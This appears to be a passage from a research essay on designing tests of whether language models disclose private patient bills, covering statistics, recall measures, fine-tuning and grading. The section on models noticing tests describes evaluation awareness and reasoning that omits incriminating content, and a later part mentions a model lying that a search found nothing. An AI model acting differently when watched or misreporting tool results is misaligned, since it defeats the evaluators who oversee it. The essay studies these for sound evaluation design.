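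The gap of 5 percentage points could easily be chance. Its standard error is about 4.9 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −4.5 to 14.5. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap between 25 and 20 percent at the usual significance level, the tester would need this many usable records for each route:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[0.25 \times 0.75 + 0.20 \times 0.80\right]}{(0.25 - 0.20)^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

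If the model recalls 60 percent of the bills it trains on, the study would need to train it on about 1,820 bills. This is feasible because synthetic bills are easy to write. A study with 200 records per route could detect only large differences.

Because the halves are swapped, each bill is tested by both routes, so the tester can compare paired results and needs fewer bills. Suppose the model discloses 10 percent of bills only when they are stored, 5 percent only when they are supplied, and 15 percent both ways. The rates are still 25 percent for stored bills and 20 percent for supplied ones, but about 470 recalled bills would be enough. This reduction depends on the model tending to disclose the same bills by either route, and it almost disappears if the two results for a bill are unrelated.

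### Measuring recall when the model declines

The comparison depends on knowing which stored bills the model can recall, and asking a discreet model won't reveal this. *FORGETMENOT* has this problem with commercial assistants, which withheld personal information in 69.5 percent of cases when they kept their long-term memory and 68.4 percent when they kept only persistent memory. The figure rose to 85.8 percent in a third setting, but the paper warns against reading the increase as greater discretion, because withholding is stronger evidence of refusal when the memory is still there.

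Each way of measuring recall has its own error. The simplest is to see whether the model answers the clerk, but an over-cautious model will refuse even the clerk. Giving the model the opening of a bill and letting it continue avoids some refusals. A model that never trained on the bill might still guess a common diagnosis from the treatment, so the tester should run the same prompts on the copy trained on the other half and subtract the number that copy gets right.

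A third method uses the model's probabilities instead of its answers. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, use random strings that already occur in web text, such as shortened web addresses and the long codes that identify versions of software files. Because the format is known, they can generate any number of equally plausible decoys. They then check how the model's probabilities rank the real string among the decoys. If the string was not in the training data, it should rank no higher than the decoys on average.

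The clinic's invoice numbers would serve the same purpose. The tester generates 99 decoys for each real number and ranks all 100 by the probability the model assigns them. If the model did not learn the real numbers in training, they will rank first about 1 percent of the time, or for about two invoices out of 200. Outsiders usually cannot run this test on a closed model because it requires the model's output probabilities.

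Ranking may also detect traces of records that are too weak for the model to write out. Suppose it flags 180 of the 200 stored bills, where completion found 120. The 30 wrongful disclosures would then be 16.7 percent of usable records, and the model would again appear to wrongly disclose stored records less often than supplied ones. The choice of recall measure can therefore reverse the result. Completion is closer to what a person could obtain by asking, so it should be the main measure, with ranking as an upper limit. A model that can recall an invoice number may not be able to recall the diagnosis beside it, so the tester should check each field separately.

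### Fine-tuning as a stand-in for pretraining

A researcher who cannot afford to pretrain a large model will fine-tune an existing one on the bills. Fine-tuning differs from pretraining in ways that could bias the test. Hu and colleagues repeated each made-up fact many times during training, while a leaked bill may appear only once in pretraining data. They also trained the model on questions and answers, which taught it to respond to questions about the people described, and a web page would not do that.

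A chatbot normally learns from web text first and learns to refuse private requests afterwards. Fine-tuning a finished chatbot on patients' bills reverses that order and may weaken the refusals. *Privacy Collapse* showed that even fine-tuning that looks harmless can make a model less discreet with records in its context. If the tester fine-tuned one model for the stored records and used an untouched one for the supplied records, they couldn't separate the effect of the fine-tuning from the effect of how the model got the records. In the proposed design, both copies have been through the same kind of training, so any damage from it should affect the handling of both kinds of record.

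The tester can imitate pretraining more closely by training on plain documents, varying how often each bill appears, and then repeating some of the usual safety training. The tester can check the imitation against the results of Rossi and colleagues, whose strings entered real models during pretraining. They tested the Pythia and OLMo families, whose training data is public, and found tens of thousands of suitable strings there. If the fine-tuned copy ranks its invoice numbers far more confidently than a pretrained model ranks strings it saw equally often, the stored condition is too easy.

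A developer could do better by adding a few thousand synthetic bills to its next pretraining run. Rossi and colleagues point out that planting test strings in an existing model is impractical because it requires retraining, but a developer building a new model has to do that training anyway. The bills would go through the same later training as everything else. Some would have to bypass the privacy filters. Otherwise the model would have no bills to recall, and the test would only measure the filters.

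### Models that notice the test

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test. OpenAI measures whether GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning considers how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, which OpenAI calls verbalized metagaming. OpenAI warns that finding no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so a reasoning trace that never mentions a test is weak evidence that the model did not suspect one.

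Synthetic records that look fake, with phone numbers that begin with 555 or balances in round hundreds, make it more likely that a model will respond differently than it would to real ones. It may refuse more often if it treats the prompt as a privacy test, or discuss the patient more freely if it treats her as fictional. A bill supplied in the conversation gives the model a whole page of possible signs, while a prompt about a bill learned in training gives it only a name. The test could therefore show a difference between the two kinds of record that would not exist with real patients.

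One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. To test GPT-5.4, OpenAI took conversations from ordinary use with identifying details removed, had the model write the final reply, and graded it. OpenAI later checked the method on GPT-5.5 and found that the simulated rates of rule-breaking typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2. A developer could add a synthetic bill to such a conversation, which would give the model far fewer signs that it is being tested.

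The same method could estimate how often wrongful disclosures happen in practice, but it would need many conversations. OpenAI estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.6 Sol replies would violate its harassment policy. If wrongful disclosures were equally rare, a tester would have to grade about 350,000 replies to find 30. Testers can compare routes more efficiently with difficult requests written for the purpose, but the results are a poor guide to how common wrongful disclosures are in practice.

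### Grading hints, confirmations and refusals

Grading an answer by whether the model refused can miss leaks, because a model can quote a protected value while explaining that it can't provide it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes 895 adversarial trials in which a protected value was already in the context. The model included the value in its final answer in 52 trials, and 27 of those answers were refusals. Counting every refusal as safe would have given a leak rate of 2.8 percent instead of the true 5.8 percent.

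Searching for the exact value catches such refusals but misses hints. If the landlord learns that Maria "is having a hard time with her treatment", he has medical information about her, although the reply names no illness. The grader should therefore record whether a reader could recover the exact fact, only its general category, or nothing. Xiao and colleagues score replies this way. They used three language models as graders and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.82 for privacy but only 0.61 for how useful the replies were. Grades for over-refusal may therefore need more human checking than grades for disclosure.

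The test should also include follow-up questions. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, these changed which strategy revealed the fewest exact facts, so a test of single messages could rank models wrongly.

Confirmations need a different check. If the landlord asks whether Maria has diabetes, "yes" discloses the diagnosis without containing a medical word. The tester can ask about the real diagnosis and a false one in separate conversations, and the model should refuse both equally often.

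The request about a person with no bill works similarly. The difference between refusal rates for people with and without a bill measures how much a refusal reveals about who is a patient.

A grader who reads only the reply cannot tell whether "I have no information about Maria Keller" is a lie. The matched test makes it possible to check, because the tester knows which bills the model received or can recall. For retrieved records, a privacy grader and an honesty grader might reward opposite answers. OpenAI checks its models for several kinds of deception, including lying about what a tool returned. A model that finds Maria's bill and claims that the search found nothing would pass a privacy test but fail OpenAI's check. In the matched test, only a refusal that discloses nothing and says nothing false should get full marks.

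### Who decides which answers are correct

Every measure so far depends on someone correctly labelling the landlord's request as inappropriate and the clerk's as appropriate. OpenAI's tests take their labels from OpenAI's own policy. Scores from different developers therefore cannot be compared directly, and a developer could raise its score by relaxing its policy.

Law is a more independent source. *PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,351 examples, each labelled as permitted, prohibited or outside the law in question. They include 214 real cases under HIPAA and 2,462 prohibited cases under the GDPR. The models tested could generally identify the sender, recipient and other features of an information flow, but were less reliable at judging whether it complied with the law.

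However, a model might separate the prohibited GDPR examples from the permitted ones partly by their style, because the prohibited examples are real cases, while the permitted ones come from company privacy policies and generated stories. Using a privacy policy as an example of lawful conduct also means trusting the company that wrote it. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's objection that laws are not privacy norms would apply even if every legal label were correct.

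Surveys measure expectations more directly. In 2018 Apthorpe and colleagues asked 1,731 American adults about 3,840 information flows from smart-home devices, each with its own combination of sender, recipient, information and condition. People found flows far more acceptable when the condition was the owner's consent than when it was use for advertising. A similar survey could ask whether a clinic's assistant should tell a landlord, a clerk or a patient's daughter about a bill. It should describe all five features of the flow, because people who have to guess who is asking will imagine different situations and seem to disagree more than they do.

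Some disagreement will remain. Xiao and colleagues cite research showing that people often differ on what violates privacy, depending on their experiences and preferences. This limits how well any model can score. If 70 percent of respondents would let the daughter see her father's bill, a model that follows the majority still contradicts the other 30 percent. Averaging the responses also hides this split. CIMemories avoided the problem by scoring only unanimous cases, but those cases require the least judgement.

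GPT-4's ratings in ConfAIde matched people's ratings far better for types of information than for stories with a full social setting. Newer models may do better, but this result is a reason to be careful with labels written by a language model, because a test that uses them might measure only whether one model agrees with another. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's warning about wording also applies here, so the tester should phrase each question in several ways before concluding that a model disagrees with people.

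For the matched test, it would be sensible to base the main scores only on requests where a large majority of surveyed people agree, say 90 percent. The tester could report contested requests separately, showing the share of people who would allow each disclosure beside the share of runs in which the model made it. A gap between the training and conversation routes would still be informative for contested requests, because two matching flows should get the same answer even when people disagree about what it should be.

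A test could also let each person set the standard for their own information. *CIDER* (2026) records people's decisions about nine versions of each scenario, which vary in how detailed and how identifying the information is. Twelve models then predict what a person would accept in a new scenario, given either no history or that person's decisions in up to six earlier scenarios. An assistant with a saved history of Maria's choices might learn that she shares everything with her clinic and nothing with her landlord. This could work well for records that users supply about themselves. It does not help when a stranger asks about a stored record, because the model has no history of the patient's choices and she is not there to state her preferences.
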